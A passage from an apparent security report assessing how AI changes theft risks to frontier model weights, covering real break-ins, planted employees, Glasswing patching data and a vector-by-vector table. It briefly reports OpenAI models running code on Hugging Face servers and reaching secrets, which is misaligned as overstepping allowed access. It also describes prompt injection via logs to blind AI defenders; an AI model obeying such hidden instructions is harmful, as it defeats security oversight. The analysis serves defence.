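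The zones can also be less separate than a company's plans suggest. Hacktron got from a public forum to internal code because employees' AI accounts were linked to the code hosting site. An assistant that can read an employee's messages and edit their code is useful to the employee, but it gives the same access to an intruder who takes over the account. A developer with excellent protection around its weight servers could still be exposed if an engineer with access to them had connected the wrong account.

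The researchers may have been able to get further than they did. Cathedral says it limited its access to data, and Hacktron ended its test within hours of reaching the code. Neither was trying to steal weights, and the public evidence can't show whether a thief in the same position would have got past the next step. Cathedral's failure against Anthropic's own software is some reason to expect stronger resistance deeper inside, but nobody outside Anthropic knows whether the same defences protect its weights.

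### Which attackers these break-ins resemble

By RAND's measures of people, time and money, both groups of researchers seem to have run surprisingly small operations.

| Operation | People | Time | Cost | Closest class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cathedral | A start-up with four founders; the number who took part is not public | Several days, of which the successful route took under 12 hours | Not public | OC2 or OC3 |
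| Hacktron | Three experienced researchers | Under 72 hours, after months of wider research | Under $3,000 for AI, plus the researchers' time | Between OC2 and OC3 |
| Models under test | Nobody directing the break-ins | Up to about three days in AISI's case | Not public | None |

Hacktron had three people, while RAND allows an OC2 attacker only one. But three people working for three days did nine days of work, less than one person can do in several weeks, and their spending on AI was well within the OC2 budget of $10,000. The main reason to place the operation above OC2 is the months of earlier research. Cathedral is harder to place because it has raised $160 million, far more than a crime syndicate's budget in RAND's table, but an attack that lasts several days can't have used much of that money.

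The models under test don't fit any class, because no attacker was directing them. The closest real equivalent would be a state that runs its own models without safeguards, or an insider who misuses a developer's unreleased model.

RAND counts an attack as successful only if it brings the attacker measurably closer to the weights. Hacktron's access to OpenAI's code probably did so, while Cathedral's access to sales and personnel records is a borderline case. Neither attack shows that a score of 1 was wrong. RAND gave OC2 attackers a 4 for known flaws that the target has failed to patch and a 2 for individual zero-days. The forum flaw falls between these because a fix existed but had not reached the version in use. But OpenAI should be a harder target than the average company RAND assumed in its scoring, so Hacktron's success suggests that the scores for small, skilled teams with AI may now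 be too low, though one success isn't enough to tell by how much.

The new evidence is that a few people with rented AI can enter a company's business systems. A state's ability to do so would not be news, because RAND had already given state attackers the highest score for both known flaws and individual zero-days in 2024. Tangermann quotes an unnamed US official who had this order backwards, worrying that if "a bunch of kids who have just started a company" could do this, China might not be far behind.

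## Fabricated identities and planted employees

The break-ins at Anthropic and OpenAI went through software and user accounts. An attacker can also try to get one of their own people hired, which RAND calls candidate placement. The company gives a new employee a laptop, a password and a building pass, so a hostile one doesn't need a software flaw to get in.

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* gives candidate placement a score of 1 for amateurs, professional opportunists and crime syndicates, 3 for standard state operations and 5 for top-priority state operations. RAND did not list this attack vector among those that could change rapidly, but AI can now write applications, alter a face on a video call and do much of a programmer's work.

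### Why RAND reserved it for states

In candidate placement, as RAND describes it, the attacker employs people, trains them, and helps them become strong candidates for sensitive jobs before they apply. This costs far more than approaching an existing employee, but it gives more reliable and extensive access. States can spread the cost because many employers select on similar criteria, so an agent trained years ago for no particular company can apply to a new target with little extra preparation.

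RAND's examples all involve states. Marcus Klingberg, deputy head of an Israeli biological research institute, passed weapons research to the Soviet Union, and Kim Philby spied for Moscow from inside British intelligence. RAND also cites press reports that the attackers behind Stuxnet, the sabotage of Iran's nuclear programme, set up several front companies to get one mechanic into the site.

Planting an employee takes a convincing identity, real skills and a lot of patience. AI can help with the identity and the skills, but it does little to shorten the wait for a vacancy, an interview and a position of trust. A crime syndicate with several months to work would usually do better to bribe an existing employee, which RAND scores 4 for that class of attacker.

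### Remote workers from North Korea

North Korean operatives take remote jobs at foreign companies under false identities. Jackson and colleagues, citing an August 2025 Anthropic report, write that operatives with minimal coding ability use AI to keep engineering jobs at Fortune 500 companies.

Keeping an engineering job is a harder test of skill than getting one, because an employer sees the work every week. RAND describes an attacker who pays for years of training to produce a strong candidate. If these operatives can hold their jobs with minimal coding ability, AI has replaced much of that training.

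AI can help at every stage of such a scheme. It can write a CV to match each vacancy, along with a supporting work history and online profiles. During a remote interview, it can suggest answers and change the applicant's face or voice. Once the applicant is hired, it can write their code and their messages to colleagues. Engineers commonly use AI for programming, so an impostor who depends on it doesn't stand out. An operative who leaves most of the work to AI also has time for a second or third job, so the same number of people can get into more companies.

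However, these operatives work for a state, and RAND already considered candidate placement feasible for states. Their government can organise the work, wait for results and keep the operatives out of reach of foreign courts. The case is good evidence that AI can replace technical training, but it doesn't show that a group without government support could manage the other parts of the operation.

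It is also weak evidence about weight theft. Jackson and colleagues don't name the employers, and the Fortune 500 includes retailers and insurers as well as Microsoft, Meta and Google's parent company. An operative employed to maintain a shop's website is no closer to stealing any model's weights.

### Which hiring checks AI weakens

Several checks stand between an applicant and a position of trust, and AI affects them very differently.

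| Check | What AI changes | What the attacker still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Identity documents and background screening | AI can produce images of documents and an online history | A stolen identity, if the screening uses official records |
| Remote interview | AI can supply answers and disguise a face or voice | Somebody to sit through the call |
| In-person interview or document check | Very little | A person who matches the documents and will travel |
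| Probation | AI can do much of the technical work | Months of waiting without raising suspicion |
| Restricted access | AI can help to attack the restrictions from inside | A way past security staff and monitoring |
| Approval by several people | AI can make a harmful change look routine | A second accomplice, or an approver who misses the problem |

A stolen identity may pass even a careful background check, because screening can confirm that a person exists and has a clean record but not that the applicant is that person. Remote interviewers used to partly make up for this by comparing the applicant's face with a photograph and listening for whether the applicant understood the work, but AI makes both checks less reliable.

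Software that looks for altered video can flag many more honest applicants than impostors if impostors are rare. Suppose one applicant in 1,000 is an impostor, and a tool catches 90 per cent of impostors but also flags 5 per cent of honest applicants. Out of 1,000 applicants, it would flag about 50 honest people and probably the one impostor. Rejecting everyone it flags would be unfair and wasteful, but the company could ask them to bring their documents to an office.

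Such a visit is probably the best value of all these checks. An impostor who lives abroad would have to travel or send a stand-in, and coworkers might later notice that a different person appears on their screens. To protect know-how such as training methods, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend screening new employees from level 3 of their five security levels upward, limiting remote work to approved, fixed office locations at level 4, and banning it at level 5. If AI lets weaker attackers use remote impostors, companies at lower levels will need some protection against them too, and one meeting in person costs much less than a ban on remote work.

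Other measures work after hiring. At level 3, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include random spot checks and software that learns how each employee normally uses the company's systems and reports unusual behaviour. At level 4, they add compulsory holidays and job rotation for people with high privileges, so that a colleague takes over their work and may notice misuse. That colleague can look through an impostor's files even if AI has helped the impostor write good code.

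### From the payroll to the weights

Most jobs at an AI company give no access to weights. Suppose a fabricated applicant has a 2 per cent chance of getting hired, and one hire in 100 gets a job with access to the weights. If AI lets an attacker send 100 such applicants, the chance of at least one hire is about 87 per cent (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰), but the chance that at least one gets a job with access is only about 2 per cent.

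A good attacker would improve those odds by applying for the right jobs, but these are also the hardest to get with a fake identity. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe frontier AI researchers as a relatively small community, so a hiring manager can often find somebody who should have worked with the applicant and would know if the career was invented. Contractors and support staff get less scrutiny, and RAND warns that even a service unrelated to the sensitive system can be enough if it gives someone access to the right room or device.

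At SL3, RAND would let no more than 20 people make copies of the weights, and each full copy would need approval from several people, including a senior executive. Shared approval reduces the risk from dishonest staff. If 20 people each had an independent 2 per cent chance of being dishonest, there would be a 33 per cent chance that at least one was dishonest, but only a 6 per cent chance that at least two were. These figures would not hold if a state deliberately placed two people, but a lone impostor with AI would still need a second person.

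RAND would allow more people, up to 100, to run their own code on the weights in an environment that limits how much data comes out, for example to 1 gigabyte per researcher per month. At that rate, a planted researcher would need 1,000 months, or 83 years, to remove a one-terabyte model. RAND advises developers to assume that a thief could need only a tenth of the data or less, because compressed or partial weights may still be useful. Removing a tenth would take one researcher about eight years, or four researchers about two. States may be willing to wait that long, but the model would be badly out of date by then.

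Real companies may fall far short of these recommendations. RAND noted in 2024 that many existing ways of working, including popular software for debugging and for studying how models work, gave full access to the weights. Some of its experts insisted that weights can't be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. At a company with loose access, an attacker who gets hired as a researcher may have little left to do to steal the weights.

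An impostor without access to the weights could also try to hack the company from inside. GPT-6.2 Astra took over AISI's hardened network without starting with an account there, whereas a new engineer gets a machine and an account on the first day. Combining the job with an AI agent seems more dangerous than either alone, because a skilled hacking agent could start from inside the network. However, a real company has security staff who monitor employees' laptops, among other things.

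### Criminals without a state behind them

Criminals have used false identities to get into buildings. RAND describes attackers who posed as overnight cleaners at the London offices of the Japanese bank Sumitomo Mitsui and installed devices that recorded keystrokes, to try to steal hundreds of millions of pounds. RAND lists the case under physical access, which it scores 3 for crime syndicates. The attackers wanted a short time near the computers, which didn't require an engineering career.

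For candidate placement in RAND's sense, the time limits in the class definitions matter as much as skill. An OC1 operation lasts several days, shorter than almost any technical hiring process, so AI is no reason to raise that score. An OC2 attacker has several weeks, which is perhaps enough to get a contractor's job but hardly enough to earn trust in it. An OC3 group has several months and ten people, who could apply under many fabricated identities and build on whichever one succeeds. The victim pays the impostor's salary, so money is less of an obstacle than it seems.

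The case for a change is therefore strongest at OC3, where a rise from 1 to 2 would be reasonable for companies that hire remotely and never meet their staff. This judgement is based on what AI can replace rather than on past cases, since the North Korean cases involve a state and the cleaners never applied for technical jobs.

Such a rise would move the defences from SL4 to SL3 under RAND's rule. This would change little in practice, because SL3 already includes a programme against insider threats, and most of its measures work equally well against an employee who was hostile from the start. A rise for OC2 would matter more. RAND says its SL2 measures don't take insiders into account, although insiders are among the biggest risks at that level. A company at SL2 could then face planted employees with few measures designed to stop them.

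### False identities without a job

An attacker can also use a fabricated identity to deceive people who already work at the target. Using AI to copy an executive's voice and ask an employee for a password falls under RAND's category of social engineering, which even amateurs had a fair chance of carrying out successfully in 2024. The caller has to keep up the deception for only a few minutes, whereas a false employee has to do so for months.

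Other schemes fall between the two. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list fake research collaborations, invented academics, and front companies that offer consulting or investment. They expect mainly well-resourced state groups to run the complex versions. They also describe elicitation, which means steering a friendly technical conversation towards secrets, and note that it can happen in online forums and chat groups. AI could let one person keep up many such conversations at once, in any language and with a plausible command of the subject.

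Talking to employees could help an attacker with the first step of a theft, finding out where the weights are and who can read them, though it can't move terabytes of weights out of a company. RAND adds that an attacker who wants an employee's help can invent an identity and a motive to suit that person. For instance, the attacker might pose as a campaigner for slower AI progress when approaching an employee who thinks AI is advancing too fast. AI makes such approaches easier to prepare, but the attacker still needs the employee to agree.

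### The recording device at OpenAI

The espionage case against a former OpenAI engineer shows that an insider may be able to do a lot with very little technology. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Employee Charged Over Hidden Recording Device* (2026) summarises the US Justice Department's allegations. Around 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found a recorder plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room. The company concluded that somebody had hidden it in toilet paper and installed it about two days earlier.

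Cameras had filmed the engineer near the room on several dates, although he had no authority to enter it. On 5 October he allegedly went in and appeared to look behind the television. The same day, security staff found a similar recorder in a bag with his wallet and ID. The FBI arrested him on 9 October. He is presumed innocent, and his defence has asked the public to withhold judgment. Lacsina reports in *OpenAI engineer arrested over hidden recording device in executive meeting room* that OpenAI dismissed him.

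AI plays a small part in the allegations. Prosecutors cite prompts to a chatbot about building a recorder, and questions to a productivity tool about OpenAI's addresses, meeting rooms and calendars. A patient person could probably have found the same information without AI. If the allegations are true, the job mattered most because it got him into the building and gave him access to internal information. His questions to the AI tools left a record that prosecutors could use.

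ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) reports that officials believe the device was meant to capture sensitive conversations about the company's technology. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list hidden recorders in conference rooms as a threat to know-how, and cite a state operation from 2004 in which Australian intelligence officers posed as aid workers renovating government offices in East Timor and planted listening devices in the cabinet room. A recorder can't copy weights, but an overheard meeting might reveal how a company protects them.

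None of the reported allegations involves a false identity, so better document checks or an in-person interview would not have helped. The engineer had worked at OpenAI since July 2025, and the charge concerns only the recording device, not how he got the job. Screening before he joined might have stopped him if somebody planted him, but if he turned against the company later, only measures that apply to existing employees could have, such as locked rooms, cameras and searches for hidden devices.

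## What AI gives the defenders

Cameras and observant staff did more than AI to expose the recorder at OpenAI. But against software attacks, defenders can find flaws first, write patches and watch for intruders using the same kinds of models as attackers. An attack vector's feasibility score depends on the target as well as the attacker, so AI can also lower the score by improving the target's defences.

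### AISI attacks its own platform

AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes a two-week search of AISI's own research platform using frontier models. The team worked on a separate test version with the same defences as the real one. They assumed an attacker who already had an ordinary researcher's access to one machine and wanted other people's data, passwords or keys. A hostile employee at an AI company would start from much the same position.

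Of the three methods the team tried, the easiest to set up was having a coding agent read the platform's source code. This produced the most reports of serious flaws but also took the most human time. Many of the reported flaws were harmless in practice or already blocked by another part of the system, and identifying those required AISI's most experienced engineers.

The other two methods needed more preparation and gave clearer results. In one, an AI agent attacked the running system by itself, while in the other a security researcher directed the model and approved each action. Both uncovered a mistake in how the platform kept its users apart. Exploiting it took five steps and gave an ordinary user access to other people's data and programs. AISI's engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed it. Across the exercise, AISI found and fixed several real flaws, including one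 that let an attacker impersonate other users.

One model found the five-step attack for under £150, and the whole project used less than £1,000 worth of AI. Two weeks of work by AISI's engineering, security and cyber teams must have cost many times more. An attacker with the same access could also afford £150, so the low price alone doesn't favour the defender. AISI's advantages were that it had the source code, knew which settings were deliberate and could fix what it found.

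### Project Glasswing

Anthropic's Project Glasswing applies the same idea on a much larger scale. In April 2026 it gave about 50 selected organisations early access to Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that within a month most partners had each found hundreds of flaws of high or critical severity, more than 10,000 in total. In June Anthropic invited about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). By October the project had verified at least 129,000 flaws of all kinds, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026).

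These are counts of flaws found, and much less is known about how many the partners have fixed. Mozilla found and fixed 271 in one version of Firefox. But KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German analysis, points out that outsiders can't see what partners such as Microsoft and Cisco patch in their own software. Anthropic (2026) publishes a dashboard of figures for the open-source part of the project, the only part with public data, but those figures also include flaws found by other Claude models.

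| Open-source flaws, 2 November 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by the models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 5,087, of which 3,225 without the firms' review |
| Patched by the maintainers | 629 |
| Patch installed by most users | Unknown |

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), a critical review by a security company, reports only 217 fixes because it counts entries marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger. By either count, maintainers had patched fewer than one in eight of the reported flaws.

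Part of the reason is that most of the reports were recent. The ledger grew from 2,736 entries in early September to 7,349 in early November, so many maintainers had less than two months to respond. But VulnCheck found only 15 more entries marked as fixed over the same period, which suggests that maintainers weren't resolving the older reports quickly either.

Anthropic reported in May that serious flaws took two weeks on average to patch. That average can include only patched flaws, and maintainers had by then patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws reported to them, so it will rise as slower patches are counted. Some maintainers, many of them volunteers, had asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly.

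Checking the findings is another bottleneck. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) said in early October that people had reviewed about 6,000 of more than 29,000 possible flaws. Less than four weeks later, the models had flagged almost 9,000 more, but people had reviewed only about 400 more. Anthropic now also lets maintainers request scans and check the results themselves.

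Maintainers then have to check the reported flaws. The maintainer of curl, a data-transfer program, had assessed 34 of 45 reports by early November, according to Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*. He judged that 19 were not vulnerabilities and confirmed six as low severity. The security firms had confirmed 94 per cent of the findings they reviewed, but they count a flaw as valid even if someone had already reported it or the maintainer doesn't intend to fix it. Their figure therefore overstates how much useful work the reports create.

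Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, objected in June that Anthropic withheld the details and asked people to trust it. Anthropic's reason is that publishing unpatched flaws would help attackers. The ledger partly answers the objection by including a digital fingerprint of each report, so that outsiders can later check that Anthropic hasn't changed the details.

It is also hard to tell how much the fixes improve security. *What exploited vulnerabilities have in common* (Tsarfaty and Begam, 2026) found that real attacks concentrate on a small share of known flaws. VulnCheck had seen attackers use only two of the 442 published flaws that it credits to Anthropic. Either most of these flaws were of little use to attackers, or people fixed them in time. In October Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that the project had not yet achieved "a sufficient reduction in cyber risk".

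Companies that fix their own code can move much faster. Customers of an Anthropic scanning tool patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks with a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.7, over three times as many as open-source maintainers had patched by November. A frontier developer can work at that speed on software it wrote, but for much of the other software it uses, it has to wait for someone else's patch or write its own.

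### From patch to protection

A patch only protects the companies that install it. *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody’s Finds* (Poireault, 2026) reports that companies take a median of 87 days to patch flaws that attackers are known to use, and 107 days to patch others. The data are from February 2026, before Mythos Preview. Attackers are much quicker. The security company Rapid7 found that 71 per cent of exploitation starts within a week of a flaw's disclosure (Pogorelec, 2026, *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*). A company that takes 87 days to patch could therefore be exposed for another 80 days after attacks begin.

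*Most open critical and high flaws are over 90 days old* (Zorz, 2026) reports that at 1,293 companies, between 86 and 97 per cent of open flaws rated critical or high were at least 90 days old. These figures don't show that companies fix most flaws slowly, because flaws that nobody fixes pile up. Suppose a company learns of 100 flaws a month, fixes 90 within a week and never fixes the other ten. After three years, about 87 per cent of its open flaws would be more than 90 days old.

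Some of those ten may be impossible to fix, because the maker of an old system no longer issues patches or the owner can't switch the system off. *Mythos or mirage* (Jowers, 2026) adds that repairs often have to wait for committees to approve them. *Anthropic Cyber Mission enlists CrowdStrike, Hitachi to defend grids* (Constantin, 2026) describes power and water systems as "hard to defend in many ways that AI cannot fix". AI developers mostly run newer equipment, so old systems are probably a bigger problem for their suppliers than for the developers themselves.

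Hurried patching can also break things. On 17 November 2026, an internal network that the US National Security Agency uses for classified messages went offline during what the agency called routine maintenance. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, blamed the outage on patches for flaws in PHP, a programming language behind many websites. AI had helped to find those flaws. Clayton said some systems did "not come back up" after the patching.

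The evidence that rushed patches caused the other outages that month is weaker. *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that banks also blamed them, but JPMorgan Chase publicly blamed a software bug. Microsoft traced its outage to a defect in a network fix and said AI wasn't the cause. The government and the companies said they had no evidence that the outages were connected or that an attack had caused them.

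Former security officials warn that pressure to patch quickly raises the risk of downtime (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Recent tech outages raise concerns over how agencies, businesses maintain critical systems*). A frontier developer can accept more of that risk than a hospital or an airline, because a few hours without a chatbot would annoy customers, while a theft of weights can't be undone. The developer still has to test its patches, because a faulty one could disable the monitoring that would detect a theft.

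### Watching for intruders

AISI's exercise also tested whether security tools would detect an AI intruder. A basic commercial alerting system flagged none of the agent's activity. A more advanced one detected unexpected network traffic and repeated attempts to take over credentials. The choice of tool therefore matters, but AISI doesn't say whether either tool used AI, so the exercise doesn't show how much AI adds to detection.

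In *The AI Security Landscape*, Meserole (2026) told a US congressional hearing that AI can sort large numbers of alerts, pick out the most serious ones and quickly write rules for detecting new attacks. Meserole, who heads the industry's Frontier Model Forum, gave no measurements of the effect. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview helped a partner bank stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer after someone broke into a customer's email account and made fake phone calls. That is a single success, and detecting fraud is different from spotting a hacker inside a network. The best test evidence still comes from the simulated networks, where AI defenders sometimes stopped AI attackers completely, though some of those sessions lasted only an hour.

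Even moderately better detection could help a lot, because a thief has to avoid it repeatedly. If a theft takes five steps and the defender has a 20 per cent chance of noticing each one, the thief stays hidden about a third of the time (0.8⁵). If AI doubles that chance to 40 per cent, the thief stays hidden only about 8 per cent of the time (0.6⁵). The gain would be smaller if one trick, such as turning off the logs, hid several steps at once.

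Attackers can also target the AI that defenders use to detect them. Jowers, who writes for the security company Airbus Protect, warns that an intruder could hide instructions in the system logs that the AI reads, telling it to ignore the break-in. An AI may also lack context and treat an administrator's scheduled work at 3 a.m. as an attack. If the AI can cut off access by itself, such a mistake could cause an outage. A simple cap on outgoing data avoids both problems, because it doesn't depend on what is written in the logs or on why somebody is moving the data.

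### Does AI favour a frontier developer or its attackers?

A frontier developer can use the strongest models on its own systems months before attackers have an equivalent. Anthropic's *Discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities in critical, real-world software with Claude* (2026) describes five attacks that Anthropic researchers built with an unreleased internal model, targeting browsers, operating systems and other common software. AISI's whole search used under £1,000 worth of AI, and a developer could afford to repeat that every day. A developer can also concentrate on securing the few machines that hold weights, without securing every laptop to the same standard.

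However, a developer's huge codebase and infrastructure change constantly, so new mistakes may have appeared since the last search. The developer also depends on suppliers whose code it may not be able to inspect or fix. Anthropic had had Mythos Preview for more than six months when Cathedral disclosed its break-in. Cathedral had failed against Anthropic's own software, then succeeded through a commercial product. OpenAI's forum was missing security fixes that already existed, so faster updates would have helped more there than a model that was better at finding flaws.

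AI products create new dependencies of this kind. In November researchers at Alt Security reported dozens of flaws in software built around the Model Context Protocol, a standard that Anthropic introduced for connecting AI assistants to other systems. *Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'* (Matthews, 2026) reports that suppliers had fixed the five flaws the researchers had made public, but many of those reported privately remained unpatched. The researchers didn't report a breach of Anthropic's own systems. But Hacktron did get from a public forum to OpenAI's code through connections between AI accounts and other services.

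Fixing flaws matters as much as finding them. Suppose a developer's systems contain 20 flaws that a thief could use, and the thief's model has a 20 per cent chance of finding each one. If the developer does nothing, the thief has a 99 per cent chance of finding at least one (1 − 0.8²⁰). If the developer's better model finds 90 per cent of the flaws and the developer fixes them all, two flaws remain and the thief's chance falls to 36 per cent (1 − 0.8²). But if the developer fixes only half of the flaws it finds, 11 remain and the thief's chance is still about 91 per cent (1 − 0.8¹¹).

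The calculation assumes that the two models find flaws independently. If the thief's model mostly finds the same flaws as the developer's, the developer's fixes help more. Some evidence suggests overlap. Nearly a quarter of the entries in Anthropic's ledger are marked as duplicates, and VulnCheck thinks other people are finding the same flaws while reports wait. But AISLE reported six more flaws in curl after Mythos Preview had searched it.

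AI therefore probably helps the developer more than the thief on the machines that hold the weights, where the developer can control the software, fix flaws quickly and limit outgoing data. Attackers may gain more in the surrounding business systems, where the developer relies on other companies' software.

Better evidence would come from repeated, unannounced tests in which outsiders with the best available AI try to reach a developer's weights, directly or through its suppliers, while security staff are on duty. If reaching the weights costs more in each round, even though the testers' models have improved, the defenders are gaining. The tests should also measure how long staff take to notice the intrusion, compared with the days a thief would need to move the weights. They should also record how many of the flaws the testers found were already known to the developer from its own models'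 searches. If most were, the developer needs faster repairs more than a better model.

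## Which theft routes AI changes most and least

AI helps most with attacks that people can carry out entirely from a computer. In 2024 most of those attacks were already feasible for crime syndicates, so the main change is that one person with a small budget can now do more of what used to take a team. AI helps much less when attackers have to enter a building, place equipment near the target or win over an employee.

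The table sorts all 38 of RAND's attack vectors by how AI seems to have changed them by late 2026. The sorting is this report's reading of the studies, tests and recorded attacks described so far, not RAND's. The numbers in brackets are RAND's 2024 feasibility scores for OC1, OC2 and OC3. "Moved down" means that at least one of the three attacker classes now probably has a clearly better chance of success, closer to the chance RAND gave the next stronger class. "Unknown" means that the evidence is thin or mixed.

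| Category | Probably moved down a class | Probably unchanged | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | Known flaws that the target has failed to patch (3, 4, 4); reported flaws without a full patch (2, 2, 3); individual zero-days (1, 2, 4) | – | Zero-days at scale (1, 1, 2) |
| Compromising credentials | Social engineering (3, 4, 5); exposed credentials (3, 3, 4); expanding access, such as gaining higher permissions (2, 3, 5) | Password cracking (2, 2, 3) | – |
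| Undermining access control | Code flaws in the access control system (1, 1, 2) | Intentional backdoors (1, 1, 1) | Encryption flaws (1, 1, 2); secret material that undermines a protocol (1, 1, 2) |
| Bypassing the main security system | Misconfiguration (2, 2, 3); less secure alternative logins (1, 1, 2) | – | Extra copies of the weights (2, 2, 3) |
| AI-specific attacks | Flaws in machine-learning software (1, 2, 4); tampering with the machine-learning supply chain (1, 2, 4) | Distillation (1, 1, 2) | Prompts that trigger code (2, 3, 4); model extraction (1, 1, 1) |
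| Unusual access to data or networks | – | Isolated networks (1, 1, 2); side channels (1, 1, 1); wiretaps (1, 1, 2) | – |
| Physical access | – | Reaching sensitive systems (1, 1, 3); planting portable devices (2, 2, 4); reaching devices kept elsewhere (1, 1, 3); penetrating hardware security (1, 1, 1); armed break-in (1, 1, 1); military takeover (1, 1, 1) | Evading electronic locks, cameras and alarms (1, 1, 1) |
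| Supply chain | Services and equipment, for software only (1, 2, 4); code from outside (1, 2, 4) | – | Vendors with access to information (1, 1, 2) |
| Human intelligence | Candidate placement, at companies that hire remotely (1, 1, 1) | Bribery (1, 1, 4); extortion (1, 1, 4); leverage over the organisation (1, 1, 1); access that the organisation approves (1, 1, 2) | – |

Like RAND's scores, these judgements describe an attack on an average technology company. A frontier developer should be harder to attack, and it can offset some of the advantage AI gives attackers by using AI to find flaws in its own systems.

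### Software flaws

The case for a change is strongest for known flaws, because both tests and recorded attacks support it. Amateurs already scored 3 on this route in 2024, when ready-made toolkits let people with very little expertise search for known flaws. An amateur whose toolkit had no working exploit was usually stuck, but AI agents can now write one. RAND gave Claude Code the capture-the-flag tasks from its earlier trial with human participants, using prompts that contained no meaningful security knowledge. The agent solved each task in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. RAND thinks novices can probably exploit many unpatched systems now, or will be able to very soon. That would put amateurs close to the 4 that RAND gave OC2, although the tests had no active defenders.

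Attackers also have less time to wait for someone else's exploit, because defenders are trying to patch. Attackers now start scanning for a new flaw within minutes of its announcement, according to *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, an analysis from the US think tank CSIS. Google found a system called exploit_agent on an exposed server (Matthews, 2026, *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'*). The system read software updates to identify the flaws they fixed, wrote attacks on computers that lacked the updates, and could launch those attacks without a person directing each step. The server also held data stolen from victims, but Google did not disclose how many organisations the system had broken into.

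For individual zero-days, OC2 attackers have most likely risen from 2 to 3 or 4. In May Google reported the first known case of an attacker using AI to develop a zero-day exploit (Rowe, 2026, *Google Reports a First*). The French-speaking activist's WordPress flaw and the exploit that Anthropic's engineers obtained overnight also support this estimate. Amateurs have probably gained less, because the published searches for unknown flaws cost ten to twenty times their $1,000 budget.

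Google's chief threat analyst, whom Matthews quotes, says most attackers still go after known, unfixed flaws, but faster and at greater scale. This is good evidence of what attackers do when old flaws are enough, but little evidence of what they could do to a company that has patched everything. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) also finds that AI is measurably changing how fast people discover and exploit flaws, and which types they find.

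AI's effect on collecting zero-days at scale is harder to judge. The Chinese-speaking group that collected possible zero-days isn't known to have broken in through any of them. States can also get zero-days by law. RAND notes that China requires people who find flaws to tell the government before the software's maker. A lone attacker with AI has to search for each flaw, and defenders with the same models may fix the flaws before the attacker has collected enough of them.

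### Passwords, keys and permissions

Exposed credentials are passwords and keys left where an attacker can find them. RAND cites a finding that 5.5 out of every 1,000 code changes on the code-sharing site GitHub contain such a secret. Finding them takes more patience than skill, which suits AI agents. One ShinyHunters affiliate searched 1.8 million apps this way. During the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's models ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and reached hundreds of secrets stored in OpenAI's own systems, according to *OpenAI's Models Were Already Breaking Rules* (International Business Times, 2026).

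An attacker who gets in with a stolen password usually needs higher permissions next. RAND gave OC3 attackers a 5 for this step and OC2 attackers a 3, so OC2 attackers had a lot to gain from AI. Guru and colleagues rated 33 per cent of the attackers in the first half of their study period as medium risk or higher, and 56 per cent in the second half. The growth was concentrated in the most harmful activities, such as moving through networks and extracting stored passwords. These ratings are Anthropic's own and reflect what people used AI for, not whether it worked. The tests on AISI's hardened network suggest that AI can work very well when nobody is monitoring the network.

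The evidence for social engineering is weaker and consists mostly of forecasts. RAND observed in 2024 that attackers had never been able to fully automate messages tailored to one person, and expected AI to make this possible early on. It probably has, which would bring amateurs close to OC2's score of 4, though crime syndicates already had a 5.

Password cracking has probably changed least in this category, although RAND marked it as one that could change very rapidly. AI may predict people's password habits a little better, but no model can guess a long random password. The attacker still needs computing power and a target with weak passwords.

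### Access control and ways around it

Exploiting code flaws in an access control system takes the same skills as exploiting other software flaws. RAND says one major type lets an ordinary user gain higher permissions, and Mythos Preview wrote working exploits for many Linux flaws of this type. A rise from 1 to 2 for OC2 attackers therefore seems reasonable.

The attack on HAWK shows that AI can find weaknesses in encryption itself, but one case isn't enough to tell how often it will find them in the methods companies rely on. Stealing a secret that many systems trust, such as the key a software maker uses to sign its updates, usually requires breaking into a second well-defended company first. How much AI helps with that is unknown.

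To plant an intentional backdoor, an attacker needs influence over a standard or a manufacturer. In RAND's best-known example, the CIA and German intelligence secretly owned the Swiss company Crypto AG and weakened the encryption in the machines it sold. A language model can suggest where to hide a backdoor, but the attacker would still need that influence.

RAND's scores for misconfiguration vary unusually little across attacker levels. Even OC5 attackers score only 3, probably because the attack works only if someone has made a mistake. AI makes weak attackers more likely to find such mistakes, as in AISI's search of its own research platform. That search started with an ordinary researcher's access, so it is better evidence about insiders than about outsiders.

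Alternative logins include old login pages and administrators' consoles that a company has neglected. RAND notes that finding one takes a systematic and meticulous search, but using it should be fairly easy. AI agents let attackers do such searches with little human effort. SecFlow's operator, for example, found a management system with no login. An agent could also search a network for a forgotten copy of the weights, but no published test has measured this, and many companies may have no such copy.

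### Attacks on AI systems

In 2024 most of RAND's experts agreed that nobody could judge the AI-specific vectors well. RAND also warned that developers build machine-learning software quickly and with a lot of outside code. JadePuffer, probably an OC1 or OC2 attacker, got in through such software. For flaws of this kind, RAND gave OC1 a score of 1 and OC2 a score of 2.

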